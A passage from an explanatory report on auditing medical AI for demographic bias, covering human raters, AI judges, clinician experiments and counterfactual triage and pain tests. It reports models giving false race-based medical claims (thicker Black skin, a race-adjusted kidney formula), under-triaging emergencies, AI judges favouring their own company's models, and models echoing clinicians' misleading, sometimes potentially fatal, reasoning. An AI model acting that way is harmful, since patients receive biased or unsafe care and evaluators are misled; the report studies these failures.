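A small part of the study does let Pfohl and colleagues check whether raters missed bias, because it uses questions for which medical knowledge establishes what a correct answer must avoid. Four physicians had written these nine questions for earlier research to test whether language models repeat false beliefs about race. Five physicians and five equity experts rated each of Med-PaLM 2's answers. No more than three of the five raters in either group flagged any one answer.

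One question was about differences in skin thickness between Black and White people. Med-PaLM 2 falsely answered that Black skin tends to be thicker, in both its outer and deeper layers, and added that this helps protect against sun damage and wrinkles. One of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged the answer. The older Med-PaLM had correctly answered that skin thickness is unrelated to colour. When five equity experts compared the two answers, two judged the false one less biased and one preferred the correct one.

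Other answers concerned kidney function. Doctors estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, using a formula that adjusts for age and sex. A widely used formula published in 1999 also raised the result for Black patients by a fixed factor, called the race coefficient, and its main successor included one too. In the underlying studies, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. The coefficient makes a Black patient's kidneys look healthier than those of a White patient with the same blood test result, which can delay specialist care or a place on a transplant list. In 2021 researchers published new formulas without race, and US kidney specialists recommended them.

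Med-PaLM 2 still gave a formula that multiplied the result by 1.21 for Black patients. That factor raises an estimate of 50 to 60.5, and the model described 60 or higher as normal in another answer. Some other numbers in its formulas were also wrong. Most raters reported no bias in the answers that recommended such formulas.

A shared error is a plausible explanation for the physicians, many of whom had probably learned the race coefficient as ordinary medicine and used it for years. But most equity experts missed it too, so being an equity expert did not guarantee a different set of errors. Inattention could also explain the misses. The typical rater spent little more than a minute on each item, too little to check a formula, and Pfohl and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause. The two explanations call for different remedies, because rest would not change the rating of a physician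 who believes in the coefficient.

The skin answer also shows how each counting rule handles a problem that few raters notice. If each rater has a one-in-five chance of noticing it, a majority of five raters will flag it about 6% of the time, while at least one will flag it about 67% of the time. The any-vote rule also produces more false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, about 23% of sound answers will get at least one flag. A lone flag is therefore more useful as a reason to look the claim up than as a verdict. For the kidney formula, one person with the 2021 equations at hand could have settled the matter without a vote.

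Google funded the study and employed nearly all of its authors, so it could choose the raters, the questions and the results to emphasise. It published the misses and released the questions, answers and ratings, so outsiders can have other people rate the same answers. They can't generate new ones, because Med-PaLM 2 is not public. The findings about the raters should stay relevant for longer than the model's rates of bias. Med-PaLM 2 dates from 2023, so those rates are weak evidence about current models, which may well answer all nine questions correctly.

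### AI judges in Rwanda

Human ratings are expensive, and developers increasingly use AI judges instead. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI judges could replace local clinicians. Five language models and local clinicians had answered requests for clinical advice from community health workers in Rwanda. Six general practitioners from a Rwandan district hospital evaluated the answers to 524 of the requests, in English or Kinyarwanda. Two clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, then discussed any scores more than a point apart with a supervisor.

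Five AI judges scored the same answers with the same criteria, and each received four examples of human scores. A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score lay within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 did best and was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma was equivalent on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Combining the judges into a weighted jury raised the best result to five.

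No judge or jury was equivalent to the clinicians in rating demographic bias. The judges gave nearly all of the roughly 3,000 answers a perfect score, although the clinicians had reported bias in some of them. A judge that gives every answer full marks can't rank a more biased answer below a less biased one. The judges did not fail this way on a related criterion, understanding of the local context, so unfamiliarity with Rwanda is not enough to explain the failure.

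These clinicians' ratings, like those of Google's raters, can't be treated as ground truth. Four of the six clinicians had only three years of experience, and none had been recruited as a specialist in bias. They also favoured answers written by other clinicians, with 2.65 times the odds of giving them a higher score, a stronger preference than any AI judge showed for its own model family. Williams and colleagues doubt that agreement with clinicians is a sound measure of quality. Still, clinicians' reports of bias give an evaluator something to investigate even if some are wrong, and the AI judges provided almost no such reports.

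The AI judges also agreed more with one another than with clinicians. Average kappa was 0.53 between two AI judges, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between an AI judge and a clinician. The AI panel would have looked more dependable than the clinicians if agreement within each group had been the only measure. A clinician's evaluation cost $9.17 per answer, compared with about 12 cents for the most expensive AI judge.

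The AI judges in this experiment are no longer the newest models, and they worked from a simple prompt, so more detailed instructions might help. In OpenAI's own tests on HealthBench, GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria examined. Williams and colleagues suggest that much of the difference could come from the form of the question. A HealthBench judge decides whether an answer meets a specific requirement, while the AI judges in the Rwandan experiment had to rate bias in general. An AI judge could probably apply the rule "the kidney formula must not include race" very reliably, but someone would first have to know that the rule was needed.

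### How a judge that never reports bias can pass validation

Researchers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its scores with those of experts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that AI judges often agreed moderately to strongly with experts where researchers had compared them, though agreement varied considerably between tasks. A judge can reach this level of agreement and still fail completely to detect bias. On Google's mixed set, a judge that never reported bias would have matched 92% of the physicians' ratings, whereas two physicians matched each other 87% of the time. It would also have matched the physicians' majority verdict on 234 of 238 answers. Chance-corrected measures of agreement reveal this failure, but only if the evaluator calculates them separately for the bias criterion.

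In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found 49 studies that used AI judges in healthcare, only one of which had tested for demographic bias. In 36 of the 49, the researchers had not tested the judge for any kind of bias, including simple faults such as a preference for longer answers. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the median number of experts in the rest was three.

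The review calls it "shared ignorance" when a judge and the model it grades have the same gaps because they learned from similar data. This is the shared-error problem with machines in both roles. The review's proposed remedy, MedJUDGE, sorts uses of AI judges into three levels of clinical risk. At the two higher levels, it calls for testing judges for demographic bias before deployment, using equivalent cases with varied patient identities. MedJUDGE also recommends panels drawn from several model families. In the review's example, three judges are each wrong 15% of the time. Their majority vote would be wrong 6.1% of the time if their errors were independent, and 11.4% if the errors had a correlation of 0.6. The reviewers assumed that correlation as a plausible worst case for judges from one family.

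The Rwandan results suggest that mixing model families, though sensible, would do little to fix this fault. The five AI judges there came from three companies, and all missed the bias that clinicians reported. The proposal's other part, testing each judge on cases with known bias, seems more useful.

### Where AI judges do better

AI judges can also be lenient on questions other than bias. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models reply. A safe reply would admit that information was missing or ask for it. Four AI judges, from the same companies as the models, then graded the replies. On a sample of 50 replies, the judges approved between 66% and 84%, while one independent clinician approved 52% and another 70%. The judges were clearly more lenient than the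 first clinician but not consistently more lenient than the second. The choice of judge also changed which model looked safest, partly because judges tended to favour models from their own company.

The experiment was small and didn't test demographic bias. Afrasyab, a physician and the sole author, served as a third rater and found that 14 of the 33 truncated prompts behind the sample could still be answered. But recognising bias often means noticing what is absent, such as a social explanation or a group that the answer ignores. A judge that doesn't penalise a model for overlooking missing information may well let those omissions pass too.

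The strongest results for AI judges come from South Africa, where Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, used a jury of three models to score 3,334 diagnoses for 300 hospital cases. They measured how often an evaluator gave a much safer rating to a diagnosis that an expert panel had considered dangerous. The AI jury did so in 4.2% of cases and a second set of expert panels in 16.7%. The second panels re-scored only 30 diagnoses in total, so their figure is based on very few cases, but the researchers estimated a probability of about 96% that the jury's true error rate was lower.

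Rouillard's team gave the jury the first panel's diagnoses and reasoning as the correct answer, so it only had to compare two texts. The second panels worked from the same material, but the Rwandan judges had no such reference. With a trustworthy reference, AI judges can evidently make this comparison at least as well as clinicians, and at a scale no hospital could afford to staff. But the reference also limits what they can find. If the first panel had underestimated heart disease in women, a jury that followed its diagnoses faithfully would have marked down any model that did better.

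The information supplied to the jury also affected its ratings. In one case, the panel judged a diagnosis dangerous because the patient had suffered a stroke at a young age, which calls for different treatment. The jury, whose prompt left out the patient's age, rated the diagnosis as much safer.

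## Experiments on clinicians who use a biased system

A clinician who uses an AI system at work has to judge its advice while treating a patient, whereas Google's raters and the clinicians in the Rwandan study only had to judge answers. Oversight rules often depend on clinicians making this judgment. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

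Toro-Tobon considers this a fragile safeguard. In his example, an AI tool flags a thyroid cyst as highly suspicious, but the endocrinologist looking at the scan sees that it is harmless. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right, so agreeing is usually less trouble. Her review protects patients from a biased system only if she notices that its advice is wrong for her patient and overrules it. Several experiments have tested how often clinicians do this.

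### Wrong advice, with and without explanations

In December 2023 the medical journal JAMA published a randomised experiment by a University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, which included the patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results, and chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was a cause. The first two cases had no AI predictions, to set a baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that three of the six predictions were from a standard model and three were from models the team had deliberately biased.

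The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of these biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. For the age-biased model, the map highlighted low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to pneumonia.

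Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital physicians, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Jabbour told the outlet that her team thought the explanations were obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model after seeing them.

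The participants were younger than average and answered a web survey, so clinicians with a real patient might be more careful or more hurried. The trial also did not test whether written explanations would work better than heat maps. Still, it gave clinicians a fair chance to recognise a faulty prediction in a single case, and most of the harm from these predictions remained. It did not test whether clinicians could detect a pattern of bias, because three biased predictions are too few to infer much about how a model performs on elderly patients.

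A hospital that looked only at its average accuracy could miss the damage too. Suppose a model is biased only for patients over 80, who make up 15% of cases, and the trial's effects without explanations carry over. Overall accuracy would change by

0.85 × 2.9 − 0.15 × 11.3 ≈ +0.8 points.

The hospital would record a small improvement, while accuracy for its oldest patients fell by 11 points.

A later experiment by much of the same team also found that wrong predictions mislead clinicians, though it did not test bias against a group. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of the same condition. For diagnoses the model got wrong, treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when clinicians saw the predictions. With the predictions, clinicians both overtreated and undertreated more often.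 Accuracy fell by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, but the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably.

The clinicians also rejected much of the model's bad advice. About 11% of the predictions in the set were correct, so someone who always copied the model would have been right about 11% of the time, whereas the clinicians were right 50% of the time.

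The experiment also tested whether hiding predictions that were probably wrong would help. In place of those predictions, a second group of clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you". Overtreatment returned to its usual level, but clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient, yet many seem to have read it as a sign that the condition was absent. A system that deferred more often for a group it had little data on could therefore leave that group undertreated, even if every prediction it showed was correct.

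### Biased advice to clinicians who showed no bias

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing population-level bias. The researchers showed 438 clinicians eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, the clinicians had to send medical help or, if the man might turn violent, the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. To produce biased advice, they trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short sentences until it recommended the police far more often for African-American and Muslim men.

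Without AI, clinicians' decisions to call the police did not differ significantly by the man's race or religion. With the biased model's recommendations, the odds that they would call the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for a man whose religion the summary did not mention. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that a clinician who would call the police for 30% of white men would call them for about 40% of African-American men. The recommendations shifted the decisions of a parallel group of 516 people without clinical expertise by about as much, so medical training did not appear to protect against the model's bias.

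The wording of the advice affected clinicians' decisions. Those who saw a flag for risk of violence instead of a recommendation to call the police showed no significant bias in their decisions, although that estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs up to 1.65. There is stronger evidence in their responses to the advice: their odds of calling the police nearly tripled when the biased model recommended it, but did not rise when the same model only raised a flag. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, a subtler bias might have influenced their decisions.

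The baseline result is also limited because the summaries stated race and religion outright, which may have put clinicians on their guard. A name or a voice might have revealed a bias that this test missed. Still, the advice clearly created a disparity that had not been measurable before. Choosing unbiased clinicians is therefore not enough if they see the system's answer before they form a view.

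The earlier algebra can be extended to cover this. If auditors give the system's answer a weight w and their own judgment a weight of 1 − w, the gap they find shrinks from s_train − s_audit to

(1 − w) × (s_train − s_audit).

If a system has a training error of −1.5 points, unbiased auditors who move halfway towards its answer will find a gap of only 0.75 points. They can easily avoid this by recording their own judgment of each case before they see the system's.

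### The same chest pain in two patients

Experiments with actors show that clinicians' own biases can be unstable. In *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (2021), Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues had 840 clinicians watch a video of a 65-year-old patient with worrying chest pain. A white man played the patient in one version and a Black woman in the other, with the same script, clothes and heart tracing. Guidelines called for immediate referral to the emergency department. Clinicians recommended this in 22% of responses for the man and 14% for the woman.

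However, their estimates of the patient's risk were about equally accurate for both. An audit that asked these clinicians only to estimate risk would have found no bias, because the difference appeared only in their decisions.

Watching the video again and reconsidering alone barely changed the recommendations. Other clinicians saw the average risk estimate of four anonymous colleagues who had watched the same patient. In this group, correct referrals of the Black woman rose from 14% to 27%, and the final difference between the two patients was not statistically significant. Nearly three-quarters of the final recommendations for the woman were still wrong. The improvement is consistent with the argument that averaging cannot remove a shared error, because the risk estimates being averaged were no worse for one patient than for the other. Better estimates then improved the clinicians' decisions.

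In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues used the same videos to study how physicians respond to AI advice. Fifty US physicians each watched one version, 25 for each patient, and answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment. They could change each answer after reading advice from GPT-4. Everyone saw the same prepared text for the first two questions, but physicians could question the model themselves for the last two.

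| Patient in the video | Correct answers before AI advice | Correct answers after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Physicians improved by about 18 points whichever patient they saw, so the advice neither widened nor narrowed the gap between the patients.

The gap was also the reverse of the one in Centola's experiment, with better answers for the Black woman. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call, or that this kind of bias is inconsistent. An evaluator should therefore measure a panel's shared error on that panel, for instance by randomising the patient's identity, instead of using a figure from an earlier study.

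This trial is reassuring only about whether physicians accept generally sound advice equally for two patients, a narrower question than its headline result suggests. The researchers had checked that GPT-4's advice on this case did not vary with the patient's stated race or sex, so the physicians had no biased advice to notice. With 25 physicians per video and a single case, the trial could also have missed a moderate difference. GPT-4's advice had also changed by May 2024, when the same prompts sometimes led it to recommend a stress test within two or three days instead of immediate referral, the same undertreatment that most of the physicians had chosen at first.

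### What clinicians may bring to an audit

Some clinicians hold false beliefs about particular groups. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, asked 222 white American medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) about supposed biological differences between Black and white people. About half thought that at least one of 11 false statements was possibly, probably or definitely true. 40% of first-year students and 25% of residents accepted the false claim that Black people have thicker skin, which most of Google's raters also let pass.

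The trainees also read two mock cases, a broken ankle and a kidney stone, one with a Black patient and one with a white patient. Those who held more false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's on a ten-point scale, and they chose the right painkiller about 15 percentage points less often for the Black patient. Those who held few false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and chose painkillers about equally well for both. Across all the trainees, the researchers found no difference by race.

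This last result poses a problem for an audit. A panel drawn from these trainees could have an average error near zero and still include people who err in opposite directions, so its verdict would depend on which trainees were chosen. Asking potential auditors about such beliefs beforehand would take a few minutes.

The study is limited because it counted "possibly true" as acceptance and most participants were students at one university, with few residents. Third-year students and residents accepted fewer of the statements than first- and second-years, so experienced physicians may accept fewer still. FORRT's *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one failed attempt to reproduce the work. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reports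 that attempt, which recruited participants from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Hoffman's team had used that marketplace for a separate survey of 92 people without medical training, so the failure concerns that survey and not the trainees. It should probably lower confidence in the link between beliefs and pain ratings, but it has no bearing on how many trainees held the beliefs. Deb and Rodman (2024) looked for the same link in language models in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*. Other researchers have since audited language models' advice on pain by changing only the patient's identity.

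### When the clinician's opinion changes the system's answer

Clinicians also influence the system. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

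When the reasoning came from an expert, the model's list included the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average, partly because the model copied it from the expert's own list. When the reasoning omitted the correct diagnosis, the model's list included it less often, by 5.4 points on average. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Independent clinicians had classed some of the misleading next steps as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of these, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models on which the team tried it.

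The researchers wrote the clinicians' notes themselves and did not vary the patient's race or sex, so the experiment is not evidence about group bias. But it weakens the idea of AI as an independent second opinion. If a physician types that a woman's chest pain is probably anxiety and then asks for advice, a susceptible model may repeat that assumption as if it were a fresh analysis. An evaluator who collects conversations from daily practice could then mistake the physicians' bias for the model's. Rerunning each case without the physician's comments would separate the two.

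### Noticing an error and detecting a pattern

Clinicians are well placed to find faults that are visible in a single answer. *Understanding artificial intelligence in critical care* describes an AI tool for answering patients' messages that suggested weight loss to people with cancer. This is standard advice for more common conditions such as diabetes, but any oncologist would see the danger. Clinicians also know things about their patients that the system may not. A follow-up appointment in a week seems reasonable, but a local doctor may know that the patient cannot get back to the hospital.

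None of these experiments tested whether clinicians can detect a pattern across patients. Each participant saw one patient in the two chest-pain studies and eight in the crisis-line study. The researchers found the differences between groups by pooling the answers of dozens or hundreds of people, which no participant could do. The experiments show that clinicians who review one case at a time let much of a system's biased advice through, but they don't prove that clinicians are incapable of finding population-level bias. To test that directly, researchers could give clinicians a long series of cases, show half of the clinicians a running tally by patient group, and ask all of them whether the system treats the groups differently. The tally would probably help, although one clinician rarely sees enough patients for a reliable comparison.

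A hospital could instead pool its clinicians' decisions by recording each time one of them overrules the system and for which patient. *Bias in medical AI* points out that doctors may follow AI advice for some groups of patients and override it for others, which can make care unequal, and recommends surveys to find out why. If the log showed that physicians overruled the system twice as often for women as for men, the system might be worse at assessing women, or the physicians might be discarding good advice about them. The hospital would need to know the patients' outcomes to tell which.

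## Tests that change only the patient's identity

A counterfactual test separates a system's own bias from that of the physicians who use it, because no physician takes part in the decision.

### How the test works

The evaluator writes a case with a blank where the patient's identity goes. She fills the blank with each identity in turn and leaves every other word alone. She enters each version in a new conversation, so that the system cannot carry over its earlier answer, and asks for a numerical answer, such as a level of urgency or a dose. She repeats this for many cases. Then she calculates the difference between the answers for different identities within each case and averages those differences across cases.

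For one version of a case,

system's score = response to the symptoms + response to the identity + noise.

Both versions of the case describe the same symptoms, so when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, the effect of the symptoms cancels out, leaving the effect of the patient's identity plus noise. Disagreement about how ill the patient is therefore doesn't affect the result. The evaluator still needs judgment to pick cases in which identity should make no difference.

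The test measures only the system's response to the identity itself. Advice to rely on pulse oximeter readings equally for every patient would pass, as explained in the section on shared errors. The test also keeps the wording of the patient's problem the same. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji describes a study in which a language model triaged cases accurately by itself but did much worse when real people supplied the details, partly because they left things out. If one group of patients tends to leave out more, or describes symptoms in a way the system handles badly, an evaluator who writes every message herself won't find the resulting gap.

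Outsiders can run the test with little more than access to the product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. By 11 January, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had used web browsers to collect the 960 answers for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They had no data on real use, so they could not tell how often people bring emergencies to the chatbot. They also could not choose or freeze the model, so OpenAI might have changed it before they ran extra cases on 27 January.

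### The test of ChatGPT Health

The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios in 21 fields of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results, which made 60 vignettes (short written cases). The researchers presented each vignette under 16 conditions by independently varying four factors: the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's gender, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care.

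For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the right level from published guidelines. Half the vignettes were "clear" cases with one right level, and half were "edge" cases where either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable.

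In the result that made news, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%), meaning that it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. All 33 answers recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The table gives the results for the four things the researchers varied. Clear cases are those that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner. The baseline for edge cases is the same vignette with a White man, no remark and no obstacle.

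| What the researchers changed | Under-triage in clear cases | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Edge-case answers that differed from baseline | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black instead of White | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 9.6% → 7.1% | 0.61 (0.27–1.36) |
| Woman instead of man | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 7.5% → 9.2% | 1.38 (0.63–3.06) |
| Family or friends played down symptoms | 17.9% → 13.4% | 0.31 (0.07–1.30) | 3.3% → 13.3% | 11.69 (3.74–36.57) |
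| Obstacle to getting care | 17.0% → 14.3% | 0.51 (0.13–1.95) | 7.1% → 9.6% | 1.63 (0.73–3.64) |

Only the remarks by family or friends had a statistically significant effect, and only in edge cases. That effect shows that the test could detect a ten-point change when the answers had room to shift.

The prompts included the patient's race only for Black patients. A White man was described only as "a man", so the test compared "a Black man" with a man of unstated race. If ChatGPT Health doesn't treat a man of unstated race as White, the comparison could understate a difference between Black and White patients.

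*Nature Medicine* published the peer review of Ramaswamy and colleagues' study alongside it. One reviewer pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged answers. After an earlier round of comments, the team had added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health triaged them correctly in all 128 answers.

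The same reviewer objected that 960 answers are not 960 tests if the variations barely affect the output. Two answers to the same emergency vignette correlate at about 0.62, so by the earlier formula for correlated raters, 16 of them are equivalent to 16/(1 + 15 × 0.62), or about 1.6 independent answers. The 64 answers behind the headline rate come from four vignettes, so they are equivalent to about six independent answers.

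### Why no significant effect is not proof of no effect

The race result has the same weakness. ChatGPT Health under-triaged White patients in 16 answers and Black patients in 19. Of these 35 answers, 33 came from the four emergency vignettes. It under-triaged one of those vignettes in 15 of 16 conditions and another in none. An evaluator can learn almost nothing about the size of a racial effect from a vignette that gets the same answer under every condition, because the system was never close to giving a different one.

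The odds ratio for race has a confidence interval of 0.51 to 7.53. If the system under-triages half of White patients with certain symptoms, a ratio of 0.51 would mean that it under-triages 34% of Black patients with the same symptoms, and a ratio of 7.53 would mean 88%. The data therefore can't rule out a serious bias in either direction.

In its reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy's team concedes that the result does not exclude "clinically meaningful under-triage of Black patients" and attributes the wide interval to sparse events "rather than demonstrated equity". Yet in the revised discussion section, quoted in the same reply, the team credits ChatGPT Health with "resistance to sociodemographic biases", a stronger claim than the data support.

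An evaluator needs an equivalence test to claim that a system treats two groups alike. She decides beforehand how large a difference would matter and declares the groups equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls inside that margin. A small sample therefore makes fairness harder to establish, as it does under the swapped hypotheses that Singh and colleagues discuss for internal audits.

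### What happened when the format changed

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the researchers' method, telling Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. The prompt did tell the system to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued in their reply to the reviewers that complete, well-organised cases were the best conditions the system could get, so real users would probably get no better advice.

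Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI*, tested how much the format mattered. In the October 2026 version, they gave the baseline form of all 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied whether the case kept its original wording or appeared in a patient's voice, and whether the model had to answer with a letter or could reply freely. Two AI judges assigned each free reply to one of the four levels.

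| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free reply | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Free reply | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's voice | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy changed by only a few points, but under-triage of the emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. In the patient's-voice version with free replies, every rating that counted as under-triage was "within 24 to 48 hours". The replies typically told the patient to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the symptoms or a home test crossed some threshold. The four-level scale has no option for "today", and the judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions.

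An earlier experiment in the same paper used a newly written asthma case and showed an even sharper contrast. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could reply freely. Two Claude models chose it every time in both formats.

These results weaken the claim that chatbots miss half of all emergencies, because the rate depends heavily on the format and on two diagnoses. In the baseline versions that Fraile Navarro's team reused, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies. The physician who audited the AI judges also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go to the emergency department immediately.

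These results don't show that the chatbots triage safely, though. An earlier version of the paper had argued that natural conversation corrects triage errors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that this does not hold in general, since free replies to patient-style messages scored slightly worse than the original prompt. Whatever the format, most answers under-triaged the asthma case when it was presented without test results. The team also tested the kind of model that underlies ChatGPT Health, not the product itself, which was not available in its region. Because each format produced a new reply, some of the difference may come from advice that really was less urgent.

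The evidence partly supports OpenAI's objection. About 60% of the free replies to patient-style messages made the advice to seek emergency care depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. Neither study let the patient answer. A test with scripted patient replies would show whether the follow-up questions lead to the right advice, and Fraile Navarro's team considers it the most important experiment still missing.

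The dispute over format matters more to the question of bias than the dispute over the asthma case. If the physicians set the wrong level for asthma, the same error applies to Black and White patients and cancels out in the comparison. But a coarse scale can hide a difference between groups. If a system told White patients to see a doctor today and Black patients to see one within two days, both answers could get the same level, and the test would record no difference. The reanalysis doesn't show whether this happens, because its main comparison used only the baseline version of each vignette and so never varied race or gender.

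Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage*, put the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up published evidence before it answers. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies and declined to choose a level in 65 cases, all of them less urgent and without test results. An evaluator looking for bias has to count refusals separately for each group, because a system's answers could show no bias even if it refuses one group more often.

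### The pain audit and the noise floor

Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to an identical prompt. The noise floor is how often this happens. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked each version of a question only once, so they could not measure the noise floor directly. ChatGPT Health still seems to have been fairly stable, since only 8 of 240 edge-case answers differed from the baseline when the prompt included no remark from family or friends.

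An evaluator who ignores the noise floor, the share of answers that change between identical runs, can find bias where there is none. Suppose a model recommends a strong opioid in 10% of its answers to a case, whoever the patient is. Two runs will disagree in 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of pairs. An evaluator who changes the patient's race between the runs will also see 18% of answers change and may blame race. If the model is biased and recommends the opioid for 10% of White patients and 15% of Black patients, the share of changed answers rises only to 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22%. Counting changed answers is therefore a poor way to find bias. The evaluator should compare how often each group gets the opioid, and report the noise floor beside any count of changes.

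Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, did both. They chose pain because clinicians have a record of undertreating it in minority patients. In their first study, they gave six cases of acute pain to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each case appeared with patients of four races and two sexes, and the models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a class of painkiller. The second study, with answers collected in November 2026, used 17 models in 24 configurations, for instance with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Most configurations also answered 50 published cases from the Q-Pain dataset. The fees for the hosted models came to $14.68.

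Changing the patient's identity altered answers about as often as repeating the same prompt did. In the first study, Mistral's Ministral 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 17% of repeats of an identical prompt and in 19% of comparisons between prompts with different patient identities. Across the second study, changing the identity typically altered answers half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did.

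The second study compared a White man with some other patient 1,386 times. At the usual 5% threshold, that many comparisons could produce up to 69 false positives on average even if identity had no effect, so Young and Matthews used a stricter threshold that accounted for the number of tests. Twenty-five comparisons were significant at the usual threshold, but none were at the stricter one. Six were significant under a milder correction applied to each model's results separately, and in all six the Black patient got a higher pain rating or more opioids than the White man.

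The audit found that every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on the ten-point scale, and in the Q-Pain cases 237 of 238 were equivalent within a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids is weaker. The first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, which is larger than the 11-point gap in one US emergency department, where 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid. The second study was more precise, and 229 of its 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within ten percentage points.

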